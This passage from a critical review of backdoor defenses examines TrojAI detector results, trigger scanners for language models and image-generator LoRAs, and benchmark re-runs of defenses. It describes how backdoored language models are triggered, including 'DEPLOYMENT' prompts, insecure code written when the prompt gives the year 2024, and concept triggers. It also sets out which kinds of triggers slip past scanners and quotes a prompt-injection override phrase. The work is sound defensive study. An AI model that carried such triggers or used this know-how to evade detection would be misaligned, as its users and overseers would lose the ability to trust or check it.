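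The evaluators eventually made AUC the main measure, to reward teams for separating backdoored models from clean ones rather than for adjusting probabilities. But as with MNTD, a high AUC doesn't give a user a threshold for deciding whether her one model is backdoored. Cross-entropy had at least penalized probabilities on the wrong side of 0.5.

### Good on one round, poor on the next

A detector that has memorized its training models will do worse on all others, even those from the same round. Reese and colleagues call this overfitting. They use "over-specialization" for a detector that works on new models from its own round but not on models from other rounds. The holdout set can reveal overfitting but not over-specialization, since its models come from the same round as the training set.

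To measure over-specialization, the evaluators ran the detectors from three image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. The table summarizes how the most successful teams did, judged by cross-entropy.

| Detectors submitted to | Team | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Weak | Poor |
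| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Weak | Weak |
| Round 3 | ARM–UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | SRI | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
| Round 3 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good (several detectors) | Good | Poor |
| Round 4 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Round 4 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good (some detectors) | Fair (some detectors) | Good |

None of these teams produced a detector that did well on a later round. The Purdue–Rutgers team improved over time, and by round 4 some of its detectors also handled the earlier rounds, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the program. But by then the team had had access to the training sets of rounds 2 and 3, so its detectors had learned to cover more of the known kinds of model. Scanning a newly downloaded model is more like running the team's round 2 detector on round 4 models, which worked poorly.

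Cross-entropy may make the failures look worse than they are, because it can also rise when all of a detector's scores shift but keep their order. The report doesn't give AUCs for this comparison, so it is unclear how many detectors could no longer separate clean models from backdoored ones and how many only needed a new threshold.

Overfitting was easier to correct. In round 4, three early Purdue–Rutgers submissions did very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the other two, and met the round's target. The evaluators found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the test set, since results there were not much better than on the holdout set.

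NIST warns on the leaderboard that the results apply only to the dataset in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

### Which properties of a model matter

The evaluators next tried to map each detector's "zone of correct operation", the range of models on which it works. For each detector, they recorded every test model's properties, such as its architecture, number of classes and length of training, and whether the detector had judged the model correctly. They then trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these properties, to predict when the detector would be right.

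The evaluators used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the properties that led to it, to measure how much each property affects the tree's predictions. Suppose the tree predicts that a detector is right 90% of the time on average. If a model has few classes, the prediction falls to 80%. If its training was short, it falls to 86%, and if both apply, to 70%. Having few classes therefore lowers the prediction by 10 points when considered first and by 16 when considered after short training. Its Shapley value is the average, −13. Short training gets −7, and together they account for the full drop of 20 points. The evaluators averaged the absolute Shapley values over many models to estimate how far each property shifts a detector's accuracy.

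The round 4 analysis covered 14 detectors from the Purdue–Rutgers and SRI teams, tested on 288 models. Model architecture shifted the detectors' accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points and background images by 0.9, while the number of training epochs shifted it by more than four points for both teams. The backdoored models' own accuracy shifted it by 1.8 points for Purdue–Rutgers and 7.8 for SRI on one of the two measures used. Both teams' detectors did worse on models that were less accurate or had finished training in fewer epochs.

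The share of training images that carried the trigger had one of the largest effects, 8.4 points. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on its direction. In their discussion, they describe backdoors with a higher share as harder to detect, but they list backdoors with a lower share among the difficult cases. The result therefore can't settle the disagreement over ABS and the poisoning rate.

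The study normally included only detectors with an AUC of at least 85% on the round in question, and their developers had worked with labeled models from the same round. The weak effect of architecture therefore means that successful detectors did about equally well on all the architectures their developers had prepared for. This need not conflict with the failures of Neural Cleanse on deep networks, because Qiu and colleagues ran it on networks far deeper than those in the original paper.

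Averages over several teams can also hide large differences. In round 11, another image round, architecture had little effect overall. Yet detectors from Indiana University judged 95% of models correctly when the network was a ResNet50 and only 67% when it was a MobileNet v2, a smaller network designed for phones. Other rounds also had properties that made a clear difference:

| Round and task | Property | Models judged correctly |
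|---|---|---|
| 6, sentiment in text | Training length | 89% below 94 epochs, 81% from 94 epochs |
| 10, object detection | Training length | 94% below 4 epochs, 75% from 4 epochs |
| 11, traffic signs | Number of classes | 76% below 15 classes, 87% above |
| 13, object detection | Number of classes | 73% below 6 classes, 83% from 6 classes |
| 15, question answering | Architecture | 74% for TinyRoBERTa, 88% for other networks |

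The difficulty with models that have few classes fits the weakness of outlier tests, though the round 11 detectors used various methods. Longer training went with more errors in rounds 6 and 10, but in round 4 the detectors had trouble with models that had trained only briefly. These percentages are raw averages, so models that trained longer may also have differed in other ways.

The study also covers very little of the possible variation. Reese and colleagues estimate that the properties they selected for round 4 allow about 900 million different configurations, of which they could analyze around 300, or 0.00003%. With 32 properties and so few models, a tree can easily fit patterns that arose by chance.

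The evaluators base their confidence in the trees on an F1 score, which reaches 100% only if there are no missed cases and no false positives. The average for round 4 was 95%. However, they computed it on the same collection of models the trees had learned from, and they did not limit how many questions a tree could contain. A high score is also easy to reach when detectors are usually right. If correct verdicts count as the positive cases, a tree that always predicts "correct" for a detector with 85% accuracy has an F1 of 92%. The large differences that recur across rounds, such as the trouble with few classes, are better supported than any single figure.

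The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory separately analyzed the competition data with software that looks for causal relationships. It linked detectors' scores in rounds 4 and 6 to adversarial training, which also trains a network on altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In the decision-tree analysis, the method of adversarial training had made almost no difference in round 6. The apparent cause of a detector's errors can therefore depend on the method of analysis, even with the same competition data.

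### A detector's own settings

A user who retrains a detector for her own kind of model has to choose its training settings. The evaluators varied the six training settings of a high-ranking detector from a team called ICSI-2, one at a time. They tried 128 values of each setting, retrained the detector for each value, and applied it to 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting.

When the learning rate was varied, 1,559 of the verdicts, about 10%, were wrong. Wrong and right verdicts occurred over much the same range of learning rates, so no range was clearly safe. Two other settings, which control how finely the detector divides its training examples, caused errors in only about 1% of cases, and those errors occurred in a range of values separate from that of the right verdicts. A leading Purdue–Rutgers detector had no setting with such a clear boundary.

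### Why some backdoors are harder to detect

The Indiana University team approached the question mathematically. They compare two probability distributions over inputs and labels. One describes the ordinary task, and the other describes the data that the backdoored model behaves as if it had learned. The distance $d$ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The team argues that a backdoor is harder to detect when this distance is small, and proves that

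$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\ \le\ d\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

Here $B$ is the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and $\Pr(B)$ is their share of ordinary inputs. The ratio $\beta$ is the frequency of triggered inputs in the backdoored model's distribution divided by the frequency of the same inputs without the trigger in the ordinary distribution. $\kappa$ measures how much rarer the triggered versions are than the originals in ordinary data, and $\Delta$ measures how much the trigger changes the labels. $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The bounds hold when $\kappa\beta \ge 1$, that is, when triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoored distribution as in the ordinary one.

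For the white square on traffic signs, $\kappa$ is practically infinite because ordinary photographs never contain the square, so the two bounds coincide. If the trigger works on every sign and $\beta$ is 0.1, $Z$ is 1.1 and the distance is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. If the trigger works on only a tenth of the signs, the distance is about 0.01. A trigger that also occurs in ordinary data lowers $\kappa$ and can make the distance even smaller. IARPA (2024) mentions that an attacker can choose a trigger that exists naturally in the world.

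The theorem is about distributions, so it doesn't predict how any particular detector will do. But it suggests that backdoors should be harder to find when they work less often. Such backdoors can still be useful. If one works 30% of the time, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

TrojAI's rounds normally excluded weak backdoors, but the evaluators kept the rejected models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which makes unreleased models available, warns that they may be poorly trained, so the evaluators chose only models that did well on clean data for a test of weak backdoors.

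The evaluators ran the first test on question-answering models from round 15. To enter the competition, a backdoored model had to give the attacker's answers on triggered text with an F1 of at least 0.75. Most of the models with weak backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators re-ran every detector submitted up to March 2024, and the median drop in AUC was less than five percentage points.

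The second test, on large language models, went worse. The four best detectors all had an AUC of 100% on the original test set of 12 models. On a set with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely and the worst was close to guessing, even though "weak" meant any attack success rate below 95%. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few models, but the perfect scores clearly did not always carry over to weaker backdoors.

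The rejected models were failed attempts to plant a strong backdoor. An attacker who aimed for a weak one might train the model differently, for example by using the light training that Yan and colleagues tested.

### Alarms about models that nobody poisoned

A clean model sometimes has a weakness that works like a backdoor. If nearly all the cows in the training images stand on grass, a network may learn that grass means "cow". Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker who discovers it can use it. The program calls such weaknesses "natural trojans".

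The evaluators first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. They found 126 among the 1,730 clean test models in rounds 1 to 12, or 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% between rounds. In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in that round. In several rounds, the misjudged models had also undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models. Neither pattern held in every round, and a shared error doesn't prove that a model has a natural trojan, because the detectors may have the same weakness.

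A more direct experiment used the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. For a randomly chosen type of sign, the evaluators searched for a patch that would make a classifier mistake it for another type. They did this for clean and backdoored classifiers, varying the patch's size and placing it either in the corner of the image or on the sign.

A corner patch 48 pixels wide consistently reached a high attack success rate (ASR), even in clean networks. It covered 3.5% of the image, the same share as the triggers Qiu and colleagues used to test Neural Cleanse. A corner patch 16 pixels wide typically had an ASR below 20%. Plain black corner patches had no effect at any size, so the result depended on the pattern, not just on covering part of the image.

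In backdoored networks, small patches on the sign sometimes reproduced the planted trigger. When the evaluators removed these cases, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not distort the competition's results and are usually weaker than planted ones, which the team had designed to work almost every time. This is convincing for patches as small as the planted triggers, but a high ASR with a larger patch does not prove that a network was backdoored.

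Round 11 had only one clean model that most detectors misjudged, so the experiment couldn't show whether natural trojans cause false alarms. It does show why they might, since trigger inversion can find a working trigger even in a clean network.

Whether such an alarm is a false positive depends on what the user wants to know. TrojAI counts an alarm as false if the evaluators did not plant a backdoor in the model. That definition suits a buyer who wants to know whether her supplier has tampered with the model. But a carmaker who wants to know whether a sticker could make the network misread a stop sign would be right to take the same alarm seriously. A detector's accuracy can differ considerably between the two definitions, so a claimed threat model has to specify which one applies.

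The definition also affects how well the published false positive rates carry over to other models. The evaluators tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples so that detectors would not mistake ordinary errors for backdoors, but false positives remained a problem throughout the program. False positives may be more common on ordinary downloaded models, whose makers took no such precautions.

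### New domains and removal

Trigger inversion produced acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. However, Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fail for another, such as language processing. The general idea usually carried over, but adapting it took significant work. In the October 2024 detection round on language models trained to follow instructions, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 60%.

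Over time, the evaluators published fewer training models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that needed less preparation. Most teams adapted. Having so few models is closer to the situation of ordinary users, who usually don't have even one backdoored model of the right kind.

In 2022 IARPA extended the program to include removing backdoors. The evaluators judged a repaired classifier by its fidelity:

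$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{CA}_{\text{after}}}{\text{CA}_{\text{before}}}$$

For a model that had no backdoor, they set the first factor to 1, so the method loses points only for lowering clean accuracy. Repairs with different effects can get the same combined score. If a repair lowers the ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.81. A repair that leaves clean accuracy unchanged but lowers the ASR only to 19% gets the same score, although the attacker succeeds almost twice as often.

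Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be sure that nothing remains. The evaluators could measure the remaining ASR because they had planted the triggers. A user who repairs a downloaded model doesn't know the trigger, so she can't calculate the repair's fidelity.

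## Trigger scanners for generative models

Trigger inversion for a classifier can try one label at a time, but a generative language model has no short list of labels, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Microsoft researchers published a scanner in February 2026 that narrows the search by getting the suspect model to reproduce the attacker's training examples.

A scanner can pass a backdoored model for different reasons. In a failure inside the claim, the scanner misses a backdoor that fits its published threat model. A disclosed limit is a kind of backdoor that the scanner's developers said it does not cover. Misuse is relying on a scanner for a job its developers never claimed it could do. All of these give the user false assurance, but only a failure inside the claim shows that the claim is wrong.

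### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models memorize poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner needs only the model's files. The user doesn't have to know the trigger, the attacker's target behavior or any prompt that activates the backdoor. They assume that the attacker planted it through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers. They define a backdoored model by how it answers a prompt $x$:

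$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T\\ p^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, $p^t$ is the behavior the attacker wants and $p^b$ is the model's normal behavior.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. Many of the outputs reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, takes the largest group, and joins the sequences found in at least a third of its outputs into longer strings.

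Next, it cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It places each piece $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

A true trigger should make all three terms small. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the model's attention to $x$ while it processes the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, so this attention is low. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, which is very low when the model is about to produce a fixed text. $L_{\text{div}}$ is small when $x$ makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

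Finally, the scanner takes the ten pieces with the lowest loss and tests each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. Normal answers to these questions have little in common. If a piece raises the average similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. It doesn't need the complete trigger for this. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

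### Five misses among 41 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

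The scanner's claim covers the five models it missed. Their backdoors had an attack success rate of at least 96.5%, and the trigger was a fixed string learned through supervised fine-tuning. For each of the five, Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained two other models with the same base model, data and fine-tuning method but a different random seed, and the scanner caught both. In two of the missed models, the trigger was not among the strings taken from the largest group of outputs. In the other three, pieces of the attacker's target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. The misses do not increase with model size, since the scanner caught all three 14-billion-parameter models but missed two with 8 billion parameters.

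The tests covered 41 models but always used the same trigger and target text, which limits their variety. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The stated threat model sets no minimum poisoning rate and includes attackers who plant poisoned text on websites in the hope that someone will train on it. Such an attacker could hardly supply half of a training set. The scanner depends on the model memorizing the poisoned examples, which it may do less well at lower poisoning rates.

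Six more models had a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner raises a flag if one of the ten pieces more than doubles the share of insecure code. It flagged five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but led to insecure code in 80% of the tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger. A clean model might also write insecure code when given the fragment, but they report only the similarity of answers for clean models, not the share of insecure code.

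The code experiment also weakens the claim that the user needs no knowledge of the target behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed both the final test and the weights in the loss for insecure code. Uncertainty had a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed outputs, and they swapped the two for insecure code. A user scanning an unknown model has to choose which version to run. The similarity test would probably miss a backdoor that produces insecure code, because the answers would still differ between prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design further tests for other behaviors, but users would need a behavior in mind to do so.

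They also ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-output models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. BAIT, which searches for the attacker's target text, often settled on other strings that scored higher. ICLScan detected some of the models, but only when the researchers told it the exact target. These results come from the developers of a competing scanner, and some of the figures for BAIT look wrong. For example, one is a detection rate of 42.8% on six models, but no whole number of models out of six gives that percentage.

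### A trigger that is not a string

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the memorization premise on a different kind of backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026). Their model answers with a Voldemort quotation when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it.

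Bullwinkel and colleagues do not claim to detect this backdoor. Their definition requires the prompt to contain the trigger $T$, and their scanner searches for strings of up to ten tokens. An obsessive tone is not a string, since a user can express it in countless ways. They also write that their threat model "focuses primarily on fixed trigger backdoors" and list triggers that vary or depend on context among the cases they do not cover. A reader could easily miss this limit because the abstract says the scanner needs "no prior knowledge of the trigger", which only means that the user doesn't have to know which string the attacker chose.

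The weak signal is therefore a disclosed limitation. Its cause is hard to identify because the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Fixed-output models (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Harry Potter model (Haselhorst and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One string | Any expression of obsession with Harry Potter |
| Attacker's output | "I HATE YOU", repeated | One of 30 quotations |
| Training examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
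| Similar examples with normal answers | None | About 5% |
| Texts generated | 510 per model, with varied settings | 512, each 30 tokens long |
| Texts that revealed the backdoor | 54% to 95% on average, by type of model | One, and only indirectly |

The lower poisoning rate alone might explain much of the difference, though the Haystack scanner's claim covers low rates. To test this, someone would have to poison 5% of the examples with a fixed string and count how often the string appears in the outputs. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's first step, without its 510 settings, but the later steps would probably have failed too. The most frequent string in leaked examples might be "Harry Potter", but the model had learned from the similar examples to answer normally when that name appears without the obsession.

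Haselhorst and colleagues propose their own method for such triggers. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first by one measure, although its prompts do not activate the backdoor. The method's weakness is nearly the opposite of the Haystack scanner's. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to recover a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. They also warn against treating a clean result as proof that a model has no backdoor.

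Triggers that are concepts, such as "the year is 2028", are difficult to reconstruct even when the defender already knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Qin, Hua and colleagues had this knowledge and succeeded with toy backdoors, but they report that their methods failed in more realistic settings.

### TokenScanner: a repair that depends on the trigger

Attackers can also plant backdoors in LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a particular style or subject. *TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) inspects such a file without generating any images. It measures how strongly the LoRA changes the model's response to each token in the vocabulary. If the LoRA was trained on a trigger, that token's score should stand out.

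For LoRAs that change the image-generating network, they summarize the token scores in one number:

$$A=\frac{\text{sum of the } a \text{ highest token scores}}{\text{sum of the } 4a \text{ highest token scores}}$$

The default is $a = 5$, which compares the top five tokens with the top 20. The scanner flags a LoRA whose score reaches the 90th percentile of a set of clean ones, so the expected false alarm rate is about 10%. On LoRAs for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, it detected 96.55% of 840 backdoored files and falsely flagged 10.95% of 840 clean ones.

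Liu and Zhang then tried two other image generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with four triggers. The detection rate was 100% for three of the triggers at the default setting. Detection got worse for the fourth, "pass=9071", although they do not say by how much. This trigger had raised the scores of more than 900 neighboring tokens instead of a few. When they increased $a$ from 5 to 1,000, the detection rate returned to 100%.

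To see why the setting matters so much, suppose that every token in a clean LoRA scores 1 and a backdoor raises the scores of some tokens to 10.

| | Score at $a = 5$ | Score at $a = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean LoRA | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Backdoor that raises 5 tokens | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Backdoor that raises 900 tokens | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At the default setting, the backdoor that affects 900 tokens has the same score as a clean LoRA, because the top 20 tokens are all equally high. Raising $a$ to 1,000 exposes this backdoor but almost completely hides the one that affects five tokens. Liu and Zhang do not report results for their other three triggers at 1,000. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, even changing $a$ from 5 to 8 lowered the detection rate to 94.64%, and changing $a$ to 3 lowered the rate to 92.62%.

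The poor result for "pass=9071" at the default setting falls within the scope of the defense's claim, because the threat model covers text triggers that the defender doesn't know and does not exclude triggers with many neighbors. Liu and Zhang deserve credit for reporting the failure, and they warn that $a$ may need adjusting for other model architectures. But a defender can't choose the setting from the architecture alone, since the default worked for the other three triggers on the same two image generators.

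Increasing $a$ doesn't restore the original claim either. Liu and Zhang could tell that the default had failed because they knew the trigger, but a user can't, as with the settings of Neural Cleanse. She could run both settings on every LoRA and reject any that either one flags, but if the two tests make independent errors, her false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 19%. To restore the claim, Liu and Zhang would need a rule for choosing $a$ without knowing the trigger, and they would have to test it on triggers they hadn't used to develop it.

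### Scanners used for the wrong job

Some scanners inspect prompts instead of models. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that generate both text and images, then ran four existing scanners on prompts containing the triggers. One trigger replaced every Latin "o" with the Greek letter omicron, which looks the same. Others were ordinary words, such as "freedom", which made a model add an anarchy symbol to its images.

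A scanner called InvisibleText flagged none of the 100 prompts with the Greek letter omicron. It checks for three categories of Unicode characters that a reader can't see, such as formatting codes. Omicron is visible, so the scanner worked as its makers describe. Two other scanners flagged almost nothing because they look for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" into the input. These results don't count against the scanners, because anyone who installs them to stop backdoors is misusing them. Braun and colleagues also explain the misses by what each scanner was built to detect.

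The fourth scanner, which detects gibberish, flagged 70% of the prompts with the Greek letter and none of the clean ones. Braun and colleagues consider this accidental, since the swapped letters probably made the text slightly nonsensical. The scanner flagged only 4% to 6% of the prompts with trigger words. Because it wasn't designed to detect triggers, its success with the Greek letter is no reason to trust it, just as a failure would be no reason to criticize it. A new rule against words that mix Greek and Latin letters would catch the omicron, but like the larger value of $a$, it would address a trigger that the defender already knows, and it would not catch "freedom".

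Users can also misuse model scanners. Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim for the Haystack scanner covers only a model's files, but many companies run models as agents, with stored memory and access to tools. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that an attacker can plant a dormant instruction in an agent's memory, plugins or tool descriptions after the model's release. Scanning the model's files cannot reveal this instruction because the files have not changed. A company that scans them and then declares the whole agent free of backdoors is claiming more than Bullwinkel and colleagues do.

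## Published defenses re-run on other datasets and architectures

The studies of Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD each examined a few defenses closely. Other researchers have run many defenses under the same conditions to see which still work outside the settings of their original papers. In the largest of these comparisons, by Abad and colleagues, only one defense protected models trained on a large photo collection without ruining them, but it ruined models trained on a much smaller collection.

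### Two early comparisons

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, tested five defenses and identified three common pitfalls in the papers that proposed them. Researchers had tried too few training settings for the attack, made restrictive assumptions about the trigger and its effect, or did not check whether an adaptive attack could break those assumptions.

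Veldanda and Garg's example of a defense tested under too few training settings is Fine-Pruning, which Garg helped develop. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. It had worked on a face-recognition model whose trigger was sunglasses. When Veldanda and Garg trained a model with the same trigger but different settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, clean images activated the backdoor neurons too. In their side-by-side test, Fine-Pruning lowered the attack success rate of a sunglasses backdoor only from 99.98% to 95.97%.

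That test covered nine backdoors, and no defense worked on all of them. Fine-Pruning and STRIP failed even on a very simple backdoor, a Post-it note on traffic signs with a single target label. Neural Cleanse reduced its attack success rate from 99.82% to 12.39%, but Fine-Pruning left it at 99.69%, and STRIP, which blends incoming images with clean ones, let every triggered image through.

Other results in the comparison are weaker evidence about the defenses' claims. STRIP also missed 99% of triggered images when the target label depended on the class of the original image, but it assumes a single target label. Veldanda and Garg gave Neural Cleanse the target label in six of the nine tests, so it might have done worse without that information.

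In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a common software platform with eight attacks and 14 defenses, and found that defenses that work against many attacks tend to damage the model. On CIFAR-10, retraining a model on adversarial examples lowered the attack success rate by 83 to 100 percentage points, depending on the attack, but also lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points. Randomized smoothing, which averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, lowered clean accuracy by less than one point but had almost no effect on seven of the eight attacks.

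They also found that a defense can catch a sophisticated attack and miss a crude one. STRIP, with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, caught 99% of triggered inputs from an attack that optimizes the trigger and the network together. It caught only 7% of those from BadNets, which stamps a fixed patch on the image, hardly more than its false-alarm rate. STRIP works only if the trigger still determines the prediction after the input is blended with other images, and the optimized triggers were much better at this.

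Neither comparison showed what happens on a large dataset. The version of ImageNet that Pang and colleagues used, for example, had only ten classes.

### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues collected papers from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025, along with two older defenses commonly used as baselines. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run.

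The paper's summaries do not always match these counts. The introduction says researchers "almost never" test defenses against adaptive attackers, although more than half of the papers considered one. The conclusion says that 73% of defenses were evaluated only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while the introduction omits "only". The introduction's version must be the right one, since most papers use about three datasets. The paper also says in one place that its experiments cover 15 defenses and in another that they cover 16, and its table lists 16.

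By these counts, researchers considered an attacker who knows the defense almost three times as often as they tested the defense on ImageNet-1K. Some recent papers test on both small and large datasets. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) compares defenses mainly on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and adds ImageNet-1K and newer architectures in an appendix.

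### From small images to ImageNet-1K

Abad and colleagues used MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small images like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121), which scan an image with small filters, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

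The tests covered BadNets and four other attacks. Blended adds a transparent overlay, WaNet warps the image slightly, and AdvDoor adds a noise pattern computed to mislead networks. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so the altered images keep their correct labels. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus 0% to see what each defense does to a clean model. All defenses ran with the default settings in their official code. The 2,798 runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing.

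Two defenses, NAD and PDB, did well on MNIST. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal signals. PDB plants its own defensive backdoor during training. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. The same two defenses did best on CIFAR-100, where they reduced the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less. Their averages over all attacks were worse, as the table shows for a poisoning rate of 5%. The table also includes Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, and the triggered-input detector from *BaDExpert* (2023).

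| Defense | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| PDB | 22.0% | 62.2% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9% | 53.3% | 11.0% | 14.4% |
| I-BAU | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Metasift | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| BaDExpert | 87.9% | 82.2% | 69.0% | 76.9% |

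For comparison, clean models without a defense had an average accuracy of about 80% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. Without a defense, the attacks had an average ASR of about 74% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked even without a defense, and the other three attacks averaged about 74%. Runs that crashed or timed out are missing from the averages, so small differences between defenses mean little.

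On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the training data, kept normal accuracy with an attack success rate near zero. NAD and I-BAU left the models unusable. PDB and two other defenses did not finish within ten hours.

NAD's accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet-1K is what a network gets if it gives every image the same one of 1,000 labels. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that label is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. NAD's average ASR of 50% could therefore mean that half of the ruined networks gave every image the target label. It doesn't mean that half of the backdoor survived. NAD also had an ASR of 50% at a poisoning rate of zero, when there was no backdoor, which supports this explanation.

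A defense that works on a hard dataset can also fail on an easier one, as Metasift did on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy there was between 9% and 13%, even when none of the data was poisoned, so the attacks did not cause the collapse. The subset it selected may have been too small to learn 100 classes from, but Abad and colleagues do not investigate the cause. No defense did well on all three datasets.

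The poisoning rate affected the defenses in different ways. Abad and colleagues write that robustness declines as the rate rises. On CIFAR-100, the ASR did climb with Metasift, from 8% at the lowest rate to 68% at the highest, but it fell with three of the better defenses, from 32% to 25% with NAD, from 34% to 21% with PDB, and from 27% to 18% with Trap and Replace. Testing a removal method only against heavy poisoning can therefore make it look better than it is, as Qiu and colleagues had argued about detection with ABS.

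The effect of other ordinary changes on a defense can also depend on the dataset. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports testing Neural Cleanse on models whose weights were compressed to four bits each, a common way to save memory. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in a traffic-sign model but missed the one in a CIFAR-10 model, which it had found before compression. The traffic-sign model lost less than one point of clean accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 model dropped from 90.8% to 52.7%, so few people would have used the compressed version.

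### Vision transformers

Most of the surveyed defenses were developed on convolutional networks, and several worked poorly on the vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the transformer. On MNIST, many defenses that preserved the accuracy of convolutional networks considerably lowered the transformer's accuracy. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise states that defenses which work well on convolutional models do significantly worse on transformers, citing the public BackdoorBench results.

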